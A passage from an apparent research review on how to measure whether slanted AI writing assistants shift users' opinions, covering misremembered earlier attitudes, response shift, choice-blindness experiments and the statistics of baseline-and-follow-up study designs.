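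Students who had taken the course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had said at the time. Those on the waiting list made no such systematic error. The course did not improve students' grades, but people who take a course expect to improve. If their skills seem about the same as before, they can still see an improvement by remembering their earlier skills as worse.

No value of w can reproduce this result. If a student was at 3.0 and is still at 3.0, every mixture of the two is 3.0. The model needs another term, b, for the change the person believes she has probably undergone:

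recalled = w × (current − b) + (1 − w) × original

Setting b to zero gives the earlier formula, for someone who assumes that she hasn't changed. A student who has stayed at 3.0 but expects to have gained 0.6 points, and whose w is 0.8, recalls 0.8 × 2.4 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 2.52, so she remembers an improvement of almost half a point. In general, the remembered change equals (1 − w) times the real change plus w times the expected one, so when w is large, people mostly report the change they expected.

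This complicates studies that compare users who have received a warning with users who have not. Suppose that an assistant shifts both groups by 0.5 points toward standardised tests, and that w is 0.8 in both. The group without a warning expects no change and remembers a change of 0.1. The other group is warned that the assistant is biased in favour of the tests, so they expect a change of 0.5 and remember 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct. The warning only gave them a better guess, but researchers could mistake this for an improved ability to observe the change in themselves. The same warning would lead people whose opinions hadn't moved to report a change of 0.4. By Nisbett and Wilson's test, none of these answers shows self-knowledge, because an outsider who had read the warning could have given them.

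Research on polarisation may offer a real example. After people read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue, they often report that their attitudes have become more extreme. Wolfe and Williams say that ratings made before and after reading generally don't show this, and suggest that poor awareness of attitude change may explain some of the apparent polarisation. The response substitution that Graham and Coppock describe could also explain it, even if people remember their earlier attitudes correctly.

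### The recalled baseline in the 2023 experiment

Jakesch and colleagues relied on people's recollections of their earlier opinions of social media. Using the assistant had shifted these recalled opinions by 14% of their standard deviation, and the researchers call them an imperfect proxy for what people thought beforehand.

Nobody recorded the participants' opinions at the start, but random assignment still reveals the error. An assistant cannot change what someone believed before using it, so if the groups' reports of their earlier opinions differ by more than chance would produce, something that happened during the study must have affected those reports.

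This difference also gives a rough estimate of w for people who have written with an AI assistant. In the model, with no expected change, the difference in recalled opinions should be w times the shift in current opinions. The two assistants shifted current opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations each, so w is about 0.14 divided by 0.2, or 0.7, which is close to the estimates from the spanking experiments. The agreement may be a coincidence, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.06 and the ratio could be much lower or higher. The article also doesn't specify which groups the 14% compares. If it is the difference between the two opposing assistants, rather than between an assistant and the control group, the matching shift in current opinions is about 0.4 and w is only about a third.

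This problem doesn't affect the experiment's main result, which compares the groups' final opinions and needs no earlier ones, but it does affect any analysis that sorts people by their "prior" view. Suppose 500 people use the favourable assistant. Beforehand, 200 of them supported social media and 300 did not. The assistant persuades 50 of the 300. If 35 of those 50 now recall having always been supporters, the data will show the following:

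| | Sorted by real earlier view | Sorted by recalled earlier view |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters at the start | 200 | 235 |
| Others at the start | 300 | 265 |
| Of the others, number won over | 50 (17%) | 15 (6%) |

A researcher studying whether the assistant could persuade people who disagreed with it would conclude that it rarely did, because most of the people it persuaded would appear to have agreed with it from the beginning.

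Statistical adjustment can cause a similar problem. Researchers routinely adjust for earlier opinions to make an estimate more precise, which works well if they recorded those opinions in advance. Suppose they adjust for recalled opinions instead, and the assistant has moved current opinions by 0.20 standard deviations and recalled ones by 0.14. Suppose also that people who differ by one standard deviation in their recalled opinions differ by 0.8 in their current ones. The adjustment subtracts 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.11, which leaves an estimated shift of 0.09. It removes more than half of the assistant's effect from the estimate because it treats part of that effect as a difference that existed beforehand.

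Converts who misremember their earlier view could also make the people who seem to agree with the assistant look less observant than they are. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of that group noticed the slant, against 30% of those who seemed to disagree, and misremembering probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Suppose that in the invented example 20% of the real supporters noticed, as did 20% of everyone else, but that none of the 35 misremembering converts in the second group did. If we sort people by the view they recall, the rates become 17% (40 of 235) and 23% (60 of 265). Misremembering would then create a gap of 6 points where there was none, which is much smaller than the 20 points observed. Agreeing with the assistant therefore probably does make its slant harder to notice, though perhaps by somewhat less than the published difference.

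Researchers reanalysing such data could group people by characteristics that a few minutes of writing cannot change, such as age or education, and test whether the shift differs between groups. These characteristics are poor predictors of opinions about social media. Political leaning would be a better predictor on many issues, but Jakesch and colleagues also asked about it at the end of the study, and on a more partisan topic an assistant might influence that answer too.

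### When people start to use the scale differently

In the late 1970s the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues made a serious case for retrospective questions. They argued that answers recorded before and after a course may not be comparable, because the course can change how people understand the question. They had evaluated a workshop meant to make participants less dogmatic, but the participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards. When the researchers talked to them, they found that the participants had learned what dogmatism was and now recognised it in their earlier selves. Howard called this change in people's standard of measurement a response shift.

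Howard's remedy was to ask people, after the course, to rate both how they are now and how they were before it. Since they give both ratings with the same understanding of the scale, the difference between the ratings should reflect a change in the person. In some of his studies, the retrospective ratings also agreed better with outside judges' assessments of people's skills than the ratings they had made before the course.

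A writing assistant could cause a response shift in opinions. Suppose a neighbour of Ruth's wants the district to keep its present tests, and circles 5, "strongly in favour", because she has never heard of anyone wanting more testing than that. While she writes, the assistant mentions districts that test every pupil each term. She dislikes that idea and still wants to keep the present tests, but her own view now seems moderate to her by comparison, so afterwards she circles 4. Her recorded answer has fallen by one point, although her opinion of the district's tests hasn't changed. If an interviewer then asks her to rate both her earlier and present views on the scale as she now understands it, she will correctly put both at 4.

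A control group doesn't solve this problem, because people who write alone never read about termly tests and go on using the scale as before. Comparing the groups would then seem to show that an assistant that favours testing had made people less favourable to it. If the assistant had also persuaded some of them, the two effects could cancel out.

A response shift and a memory error can look exactly alike. Conway and Ross's students rated their former skills lower after the course, as they would have if the course had taught them what good note-taking involves. But the researchers had asked them to recall their original ratings, which should be the same whatever they had since learned about the scale. Howard could use outside judges to decide which ratings of a skill were more accurate, but nobody can do that for an opinion such as Ruth's, because there is no correct amount of enthusiasm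 for standardised tests.

Response shifts are also more likely when a question uses words such as "dogmatic", "skilled" or "strongly in favour", which leave people to supply their own standard. A specific question such as "Should the district stop testing nine-year-olds next year?" leaves them much less room, and a change from yes to no is hard to explain as a new understanding of the question. For most research on assistants and policy opinions, asking specific questions like this seems better than asking retrospective ones and accepting the memory errors that come with them.

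A researcher who has to use a general scale and has the earlier answers can end by asking people which number they circled before and where they would now place the opinion they held then. Their answers can help separate the possibilities. If Ruth's neighbour correctly remembers circling 5 but says she would now call the same opinion a 4, her use of the scale has probably changed. If she insists that she circled a 4 this morning, the questionnaire shows that she is wrong, but not whether she forgot the number or worked it out again on her new scale.

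## Choice blindness and the defence of answers people never gave

A stored questionnaire can show that Ruth has misremembered her earlier opinion, but only if the questionnaire is accurate. If someone had altered her answers, she might not notice. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers show people a choice or an answer that is not theirs and present it as their own. Many people accept it and give reasons for it. Johansson and colleagues describe the method as a way to resume the research that Nisbett and Wilson began.

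Choice blindness experiments can test an individual's explanation, which the earlier experiments could not. When shoppers explained why they had picked the right-hand stockings, the researchers knew from the totals that position had influenced some of them, but not which ones. In a choice blindness experiment, the researchers know what each person chose, so if someone explains why she chose the other option, her explanation can't be the reason for her real choice.

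### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) ran the best-known version with 120 people, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. On some rounds, the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

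Each participant saw 15 pairs of faces. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph and used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected. The faces were out of sight for about two seconds.

Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) straight away. Counting those they identified in an interview afterwards, they caught at most 26%. Some participants had only two or five seconds to choose, but even those with unlimited time and two dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% immediately. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports a later experiment in which 60 people caught about 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones, including swaps they identified afterwards.

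Raters compared explanations given after a swap with explanations of real choices, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in detail, emotion or confidence. Some people mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had. Others were clearly describing the face they had chosen. One person praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a different woman, who looked solemn.

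The researchers also described the experiment as a hypothetical to people who had shown no sign of noticing a swap, and asked whether they would notice one. Among those who had missed every swap, 84% thought they would.

### Reversed answers in surveys

Few people have a considered opinion on which of two strangers is more attractive, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same idea on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight terrorism.

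Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the first page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted", for example. The participants' ratings were still in place, so they now expressed the opposite opinions. Participants read three of their answers aloud, two of them reversed, and the experimenter restated each position before discussing it.

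Participants caught 41% of the reversals on the spot, usually by saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants missed at least one. The reversals they missed were large, averaging 4.4 points. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged which side each explanation supported. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that at least one explanation argued against the participant's original view.

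Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick in the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Participants marked their agreement with 12 policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 people, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the opposing coalition and stuck it over the first. The second sheet changed nearly seven answers per person. Participants explained about four of the changed answers and corrected only 22% of those.

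The experimenter and the participant then added up the answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that put them on the wrong side. Their voting intentions moved by an average of 15.9 millimetres toward the false total on a 100-millimetre scale. In a control group of 47 people with genuine answer sheets, voting intentions moved by 1.7 millimetres toward the real total.

The researchers conclude that 48% of participants were open to changing coalition, but this figure includes the 12% who were undecided before and after. Another 10% switched coalitions, 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and 6% went from undecided to supporting one. The researchers measured all this within minutes and then revealed the trick, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone voted differently.

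In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) moved people's answers toward the middle instead of reversing them. Before the 2016 presidential election, they asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage. The 69 people whose answers were altered corrected 12% of the altered answers they discussed. When the experimenter told them that most of their answers were "open-minded", 94% justified this. One said that "it's important to be open-minded".

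In an online version, 405 people corrected 41% of the alterations. The altered answers did not change overall ratings of the candidates in either version. People may also accept being described as open-minded more readily than having their views reversed, because the description is flattering.

### Whether the altered opinion lasts

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who accept a wrong answer as their own in conversation also come to believe it. At Lund University in Sweden, 140 participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, including two that the tablet had moved across the midpoint. A random half of the participants only confirmed their answers, while the other half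 also gave reasons. Everyone could press a button to change an answer.

Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers during the conversation. They rated the four statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The researchers chose at random which answers to alter, so the fairest test compares all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones. A few minutes later, the altered answers had moved 12.8 points further toward the false side than the unaltered ones. After a week, the difference was 4.6 points.

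This average includes the answers that people corrected, which barely moved. If we assume that corrected alterations had no effect, the whole 4.6 points came from the 52% that people accepted, an average of about 9 points per accepted answer. After a week, 41% of the accepted answers were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original, compared with 12% of the unaltered answers.

The effect of giving reasons is less certain. Among accepted answers, the immediate shift was 9.6 points larger when people had explained them. But participants chose which alterations to accept, and those who had to give reasons corrected 53% of them, compared with 44% for the others. The alterations they accepted may therefore have concerned issues they cared less about. Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only 3.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, which could easily be chance. A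 second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern, but it used the same design and has the same weakness.

The experiment is also relevant to why opinions shift when people write with an assistant. These participants' opinions changed even though nobody gave them new arguments. Self-perception can explain the change, since someone who sees her own mark on the "agree" side may infer that she agrees. Biased scanning could explain the additional effect of giving reasons, if that effect is real. Either process might therefore change a political opinion, but this experiment can't show that it does so during co-writing.

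An accepted swap can also affect memory. When Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom switched pictures of faces or abstract patterns, people often remembered the replacement as the one they had chosen when their memory was tested later. The effect on preferences may not last for faces. According to the 2018 article, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found a change in preference shortly after a swap but none a week later.

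### No change of vote in Argentina

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the Swedish election study before Argentina's 2015 presidential vote. On the streets of Buenos Aires, 56 people caught 40% of the altered answers they discussed. No one who had a preferred candidate switched to the other. If people switched at the Swedish rate of 10%, a group of 50 would contain no switchers only about once in 200 attempts.

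Another 3,106 people completed an online version. The program altered two answers for each of the 2,472 people in the treatment group, then showed them a claim that an algorithm had found their opinions closer to the candidate they did not support. In the treatment group, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in the control group. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost three percentage points.

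The two countries' results are somewhat closer than they look. The Swedish researchers measured voting intention on a continuous scale, and most of the shifts they found were too small to move a person from one side to the other. The Argentine researchers asked which candidate people would vote for, so they could have missed people who became less sure of their choice. Some participants in Buenos Aires also explained that they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, or that the survey had not covered their real political beliefs.

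The Argentine result still limits what we can conclude from choice blindness, because people may accept an answer they never gave about a tax or a welfare policy without changing the larger decision it seems relevant to. The American study supports this. Its participants accepted altered views of the candidates' traits but rated the candidates much as the control group did. The best evidence of a lasting shift comes from the 2018 experiment and concerns the same statements whose answers the researchers had altered.

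The online participants in Argentina also rated their confidence in each answer before the program asked whether they wanted to change it. Among the 816 people who kept both altered answers, 60% were less confident in those than in their two genuine answers. People might be less confident in any moderate answer, and the altered answers always appeared just across the midpoint, at 40 or 60 out of 100. So the researchers compared the altered answers with genuine answers in the same range. Average confidence was 74 for altered answers and 80 for genuine ones.

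Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. The finding suggests that some people's original opinions still affected their responses, but not that the effect was unconscious. Someone may have thought that an answer looked slightly wrong and not bothered to change it.

### Swaps among people rating AI answers

Wu asked 50 participants to choose between AI-written answers and then swapped some of their choices. The participants were judging unfamiliar texts rather than stating opinions. Each person experienced four swaps, and each time had to justify the supposed choice in writing. Wu reports that people missed 91% of the 200 swaps, but the content of their justifications makes this figure harder to interpret.

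| Content of the justification | Number out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 (9%) |
| Matched the answer they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Matched the answer on the page | 42 (21%) |
| Too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 (35.5%) |

Only 42 justifications clearly defended the swapped-in answer. In one, a participant who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star praised the swapped-in answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

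Wu takes the 69 justifications that matched the original choice as a sign of implicit memory, in which people draw on their earlier choice without realising that the page contradicts it. Some of these people may have written from memory without reading the page. Others may have noticed the wrong answer, assumed a technical fault and carried on. The boundaries between the categories are also uncertain, because language models sorted the justifications, with a manual check, and two answers to the same question often share content.

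Eleven people objected to at least one swap, and another nine described the swapping only in the final questionnaire, so 40% of participants showed some awareness of it.

### Whether people really missed the swaps

Participants may notice a swap and say nothing out of politeness. To find such people, Johansson and colleagues asked participants increasingly specific questions at the end of the experiment, then explained the trick and let anyone who had suspected something pick out the swapped photographs. Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that these interviews gave evidence against the idea that participants were afraid to object. However, people who were too polite to object at first may also be too polite to admit later that they noticed.

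The online studies are better evidence because no experimenter was watching, and people still let 59% of the alterations pass in the American version and 55% in the Argentine one. Politeness also can't easily explain why participants in the 2018 study gave shifted answers on paper a week later, though a wish to seem consistent might have contributed.

In the American study, detection was much higher online (41%) than in person (12%). Politeness could explain part of that gap, but Strandberg and colleagues suggest other reasons. People know that websites malfunction, but few have seen a mark on paper move. Online participants were also told to check their answers, and did not have to explain each one aloud. In Argentina, where online participants likewise did not have to defend each answer, detection was only slightly higher online (45%) than in the street (40%).

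Inattention could plausibly explain some of Wu's results, but less plausibly those of the face-to-face studies. In a preliminary experiment by Johansson and colleagues, an eye-tracker confirmed that 18 people looked at the faces before and after choosing, yet they still missed 63% of the swaps. The people in the moral survey read the reversed statements aloud.

Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have caught the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. Their experiment therefore measures what people notice when they have no reason to be suspicious, and most people use an AI assistant in the same unsuspecting way.

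People may miss reversals because they had no real opinion to begin with. Consistent with this, people in the moral survey and in Argentina were more likely to catch an altered answer if they had strongly agreed or disagreed with the statement. Supporters of Argentina's government were especially good at catching alterations on welfare and the distribution of wealth, and its opponents were especially good at catching alterations on corruption.

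But this protection is limited. People in the moral survey missed 31% of the reversals of their most extreme answers, even though these reversals moved the answers from one end of the scale to the other. In the street experiment by Rieznik and colleagues, the expected detection rate was only 40% at the highest level of agreement, although they write that it is almost impossible to trick people who agree very strongly.

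People's general descriptions of themselves were even less useful for predicting who would notice a reversal. In the two Swedish surveys, people who said they held strong moral opinions or were certain of their politics caught no more reversals than others. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that the personal relevance of a choice made no difference among younger participants.

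The 2018 experiment can be used to test whether people were just guessing. The researchers chose at random which answers to alter, so people would also have accepted alterations to about half of the answers that were left alone. If those answers had been guesses, half of them, or about a quarter of all unaltered answers, would have crossed the midpoint a week later. Only 12% of the unaltered answers did. Some people may have remembered where they had put their mark, but many of these opinions seem to have been fairly stable as long as nobody altered the record.

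People may judge what they chose partly from outward signs, such as a mark on paper. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the reverse of choice blindness: people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted because they had reached it through an incorrect movement. If they had checked the outcome against their preference, they would have known it was the right one.

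Some evidence also suggests that people who seem to miss a swap are sometimes partly aware of it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured participants' pupil size during the task and report signs that some detect swaps without mentioning them. The lower confidence in Argentina and the justifications in Wu's study also suggest partial awareness.

How many swaps people miss therefore depends on what the researchers count as noticing.

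| Experiment | One way of counting | Another way of counting |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2005 | 13% of swaps noticed at once | Up to 26%, including those identified afterwards |
| Moral survey, 2012 | 41% of reversals caught on the spot | 47%, including those reported afterwards |
| Online survey in Argentina, 2017 | 45% of altered answers that people asked to change | 41%, after allowing for changes unrelated to the alteration |
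| AI answers, 2026 | 9% of swaps that people objected to in writing | 40% of participants who showed some awareness |

The Argentine figure needs adjusting because people also asked to change 7% of their unaltered answers. If they would have changed the same share of altered answers for unrelated reasons, the rate of real detection is (0.45 − 0.07)/(1 − 0.07), or 41%. The other studies may need a similar correction, since a participant can say she misread a statement when in fact she changed her mind.

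The wording of the interview also affects how many detections are recorded. If Johansson and colleagues had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd, they would have recorded just one further detection. They also concede that people would probably have detected more swaps if asked after each one to choose between the two faces again. Asking for that second choice would have been the better test by the standard of sensitivity that Newell and Shanks set for tests of awareness. A lenient count is appropriate for finding out whether people had any awareness of a swap, but a strict count is needed to find out how often a wrong record would go uncorrected.

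### What carries over to AI assistants

Choice blindness experiments give people false feedback about their own answers, whereas a slanted assistant offers suggestions that users can accept or reject, and usually makes no claim about what they already think. Ruth's autocomplete tool, for example, never told her that she had circled 4 that morning. The share of people who miss a swapped answer is therefore not an estimate of how many will miss a slant in an assistant's suggestions. Evidence that co-writing changes opinions has to come from the co-writing experiments, not from the lasting shifts in the 2018 study.

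Some uses of assistants resemble the swap more closely. A chatbot may summarise a long conversation, store notes about its user's preferences or begin an answer with "Since you support the tests". If the user had said the opposite, she would be receiving false feedback about her own opinion. In the studies of edited paragraphs, people also often approved an AI's rewriting of their political views, although they could compare the two versions.

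None of the choice blindness experiments tested an assistant's summary of its user's opinions. A test could have people discuss several issues with a chatbot, then give a random half an accurate summary of their opinions and the rest a summary with one opinion reversed. The researchers would count the corrections and measure everyone's opinions a week later. People might catch more errors than participants did in the paper experiments, since they know that software makes mistakes.

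A fluent explanation of an opinion gives an interviewer little evidence of whether the person held it before using an assistant. In the moral survey, raters' judgments of people's arguments matched the displayed rating about as well for reversed answers as for genuine ones, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.59. Suppose Ruth fluently explains why she has always valued standardised tests. If her interviewer thought beforehand that there was an even chance she held this view before using the assistant, that estimate should stay about the same. Her explanation doesn't suggest that the view is new, either, because people explain their genuine opinions just as fluently.

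Asking people to confirm a stored answer is also a poor way to check it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stored answers are wrong. If participants dispute half of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones, roughly the rates in the studies above, they will dispute 25 wrong answers and about 67 correct ones. Nearly three quarters of their objections will be mistaken, and the other 25 wrong answers will go undisputed. It is safer to keep the original answers where neither the participant nor the interviewer can change them.

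An interviewer should record Ruth's present opinion before showing her any earlier answer. If that answer was recorded wrongly, seeing it first may shift her opinion toward it, as happened in the 2018 study. Asking for reasons seems less risky when the record is correct, since participants who explained their unaltered answers later changed them no more than participants who only confirmed theirs.

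## Measuring a shift without relying on memory or introspection

An unaltered record of Ruth's answers shows what she thought before she used her autocomplete tool, but measuring a shift also requires a comparison with people who wrote without it. The procedure below combines recorded baselines with random assignment. The researcher also asks about influence, but only after recording everyone's attitudes, so that the answers can be compared with the measured shift.

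### Recording attitudes in advance

A few weeks before the writing session, participants fill in a survey about the issue under study and several others. The gap gives them time to forget their exact answers, and the other issues hide which one is being studied. The second co-writing experiment of 2026 also used a gap of a few weeks.

The other issues also serve as a check if everyone answers the whole survey again afterwards. An assistant that discussed only standardised tests should not change opinions on nuclear power. If those opinions also seem to have moved, the assistant may have changed how people fill in surveys rather than what they think about testing.

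A study needs fewer people if it asks several specific questions about the main issue and averages the answers, because the average is more stable over time than the answer to a single question. Suppose the answers to one question correlate at 0.5 with the same people's answers a few weeks later, and that the instability is random and separate for each question. The average of four such questions would then correlate at 0.8 with its later value.

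Some people will take the first survey and never come back. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the promised gain in precision from designs like this assumes the design doesn't reduce the sample. People who leave before random assignment make the sample smaller and perhaps less typical, but they don't make the groups differ. Researchers should therefore assign each person to a group when that person opens the second session, not at sign-up.

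People who quit after assignment can distort the result more. In the 2023 experiment, 6% of those admitted to the task did not finish it. Suppose that 6% of assisted writers quit because the suggestions annoy them, and that these writers would have scored two points lower than the rest. Their absence would raise the group's average by 0.12 points, which is more than half of a 0.2-point shift. With recorded baselines, the researcher can at least check whether the people who quit each group started with different opinions.

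Before collecting any data, the researcher should also publish a plan that names the main question, the comparison and the rules for excluding people. According to *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, both of the 2026 experiments had such a plan. Without one, a researcher who asks five unrelated questions has a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" result even if the assistant has no effect.

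### Assigning people to assistants

The full design randomly assigns people to four groups, all of which write about the same issue. One group writes alone, one has an even-handed assistant, and the other two have assistants slanted in opposite directions. Each comparison between groups measures a different effect.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Slanted assistant and no assistant | The whole shift |
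| Slanted and even-handed assistant | What the slant adds |
| Even-handed assistant and no assistant | The effect of having an assistant at all |
| Two opposite slants | The distance between the two slanted groups |

An assistant instructed to be even-handed may still favour one side, so outside raters should sort a sample of its suggestions by the side each one favours. They should do the same for the slanted versions.

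A researcher who can't run all four groups has to choose which to compare. Comparing two assistants with opposite slants requires the fewest people. If each assistant shifts opinions by 0.2 standard deviations in its own direction, the groups end up 0.4 apart, and 99 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting one assistant's shift of 0.2 against a control group takes 393 per group. But comparing opposite slants can't show whether both assistants moved people or only one did. To find out whether a particular product influences its users, it is better to compare people who use it with people who use no assistant.

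Having everyone write once with the assistant and once without, in random order, and averaging the two comparisons is likely to mismeasure the shift, even if it seems more efficient. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that this average is correct only if the first session's after-effects on the second are equal, on average, for both orders. Those after-effects probably differ here, because only people who used the slanted assistant first bring a new opinion from it into the second session.

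Suppose the assistant shifts opinions by 0.4 points, and 0.3 of that remains in the second session. In the first session, the two groups differ by 0.4, which is the true effect. In the second, they differ by only 0.1, because the writers now working without the assistant are still influenced by having used it earlier. Averaging the two sessions gives an estimate of 0.25.

Researchers often test for unequal after-effects and combine the sessions if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test is usually less likely to detect a problem than the first session alone is to detect the treatment's effect. To illustrate, they used real data on support for welfare spending and subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of people who had received the two versions in one of the orders, but the test still found no unequal after-effects. They endorse the design when researchers can explain why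 the after-effects should be equal, but equal after-effects would be hard to argue for with an assistant meant to change opinions.

### Asking afterwards, in the right order

After the session, participants answer the attitude questions again in the original wording, mixed with the same unrelated questions. They see questions about influence only after they finish these pages, and they can't go back, because any question about influence could change the attitudes they report.

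The questions about influence can affect one another too, so their order also matters. One reasonable order is:

1. Has your view of the tests changed since the first survey, and in which direction?
2. What did you answer in the first survey?
3. What, if anything, affected your view today?
4. What would you have answered today if you had written without the tool?
5. Of the suggestions you saw, how many in ten favoured the tests?
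6. What do you think this study was about?

The open question about causes comes before the question that names the tool. The question about slant comes near the end because it may lead people to expect that they have changed. Someone who has just said that her view is the same may feel obliged to recall the same number, so a random half of participants could get the first two questions in reverse order. The control group should answer those two questions as well.

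Another short survey some weeks later would show whether the shift lasts, which neither co-writing study tested.

At the end, the researcher has to tell participants about the slant. The debriefing in 2026 made no significant difference to the shift, so it seems sensible to also show people the arguments that the assistant left out, though nobody has tested this in these experiments.

### Whether the first measurement changes the result

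If people feel committed to an opinion they stated in a first survey, as Jakesch and colleagues feared, the assistant will look less influential than it is. The survey could also make the assistant look more influential than it is, by revealing the study's purpose to people who want to please the researcher.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested these worries in six studies by comparing designs that measured the outcome once with designs that measured it repeatedly. The effects tended to be the same, and the repeated designs estimated them much more precisely. They recommended that researchers measure the outcome more than once "whenever possible", and many followed that advice.

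A much larger test found that asking people the outcome question beforehand can shrink the measured effect. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six well-known political science experiments on three samples of American adults, 13,163 people in all. They randomly assigned people in each experiment to answer the outcome question only afterwards or both before and after. In one experiment, some participants learned that foreign aid is about 1% of the federal budget. In the sample from Prolific, this raised support for aid by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people asked only afterwards, but by 0.068 among people asked both times.

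Sixteen of the 18 comparisons went in this direction. Across all of them, asking twice reduced the estimated effect by 20% (plausible range about 12% to 29%). Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measurement for most studies, because it cut the standard error by a median of 49%. That figure includes experiments in which each person received both versions of a question. In the experiments that compared separate groups, as a study of assistants normally would, the standard error fell by 31% to 48%.

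Each additional question between the two measurements increased the loss by about 1.4% of the average effect, though Jordan and colleagues say this may be negligible. All the measurements took place within a single survey, so the result doesn't show whether a gap of several weeks would reduce the loss.

The cause of the loss is also uncertain. Among people who correctly described whether and how their answer had changed, asking twice reduced the effect by 54%, compared with 2% among everyone else. This would fit the explanation that people who remember their first answer try to stay consistent with it. But the treatment affected who described their change correctly, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Jordan and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

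A researcher can test for the problem with the four-group design Richard Solomon proposed in 1949. The researcher gives the first survey to only half the participants, then randomly assigns the assistant within each half. If the assisted and control groups differ by 0.40 points among people who took the first survey and by 0.50 points among those who did not, the first survey has reduced the measured shift by 0.10 points.

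Such a test needs a large sample because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. Suppose the real shift is 0.2 standard deviations and taking the first survey reduces the measured shift by a fifth, or 0.04. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, a study would need nearly 15,000 people in each of the four groups, even with a baseline that correlates at 0.7 with the later answers. If the survey halved the measured shift, the study would need about 2,400 per group. A typical study can therefore rule out only a severe distortion this way. Leaving out the first survey for some people is still worthwhile if the researcher strongly suspects a severe distortion, and their answers also contribute to the main estimate.

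The evidence so far suggests that measuring people's opinions before they use an assistant makes the assistant's influence look smaller. If a study finds a shift, the first measurement is therefore unlikely to explain it. But a study that measures opinions first and finds no shift may have missed a small one.

### The estimate and the number of people it takes

With the data in hand, the researcher fits this equation to everyone's answers:

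post = a + b × treatment + c × baseline

Here "post" is a person's attitude after the session, "treatment" is 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for the control group, and "baseline" is the person's attitude recorded before the session. A statistics program finds the values of a, b and c that fit the data best. The estimated shift is b, the difference in later attitude between assisted and unassisted writers who started from the same answer. The estimated difference in later attitude for each one-point difference in earlier attitude is c.

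The baseline makes b more precise because it accounts for differences between people that existed before anyone used the assistant. If baseline and outcome correlate at r, the share of the outcome's variation that remains is 1 − r². At r = 0.7 this is 0.51, so the study needs about half as many people. This correlation is realistic for political views. In 2017, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues reported that self-reported attitudes, including political ones, correlated at 0.75 on average with the same people's answers one to two months later.

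Many researchers instead subtract each person's baseline from their later answer and compare the average changes. This is the same as setting c to 1. The table shows how many people per group each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations.

| Correlation of baseline and outcome | Fitting the equation | Subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 393 | 785 |
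| 0.3 | 358 | 550 |
| 0.5 | 295 | 393 |
| 0.7 | About 200 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 79 |

When the correlation between the baseline and the later measurement is below 0.5, subtracting the baseline is worse than ignoring it. In a study of reasonable size, fitting the equation is never worse than either method, so there is little reason to subtract.

If asking people twice reduces the measured shift by a fifth, then at a correlation of 0.7 the study would need about 313 people per group rather than 200. That is still fewer than the 393 it would need without a baseline. But for a true shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the design without a baseline gives the more accurate estimate above about 600 people per group, because adding participants reduces random error but not the error from asking twice.

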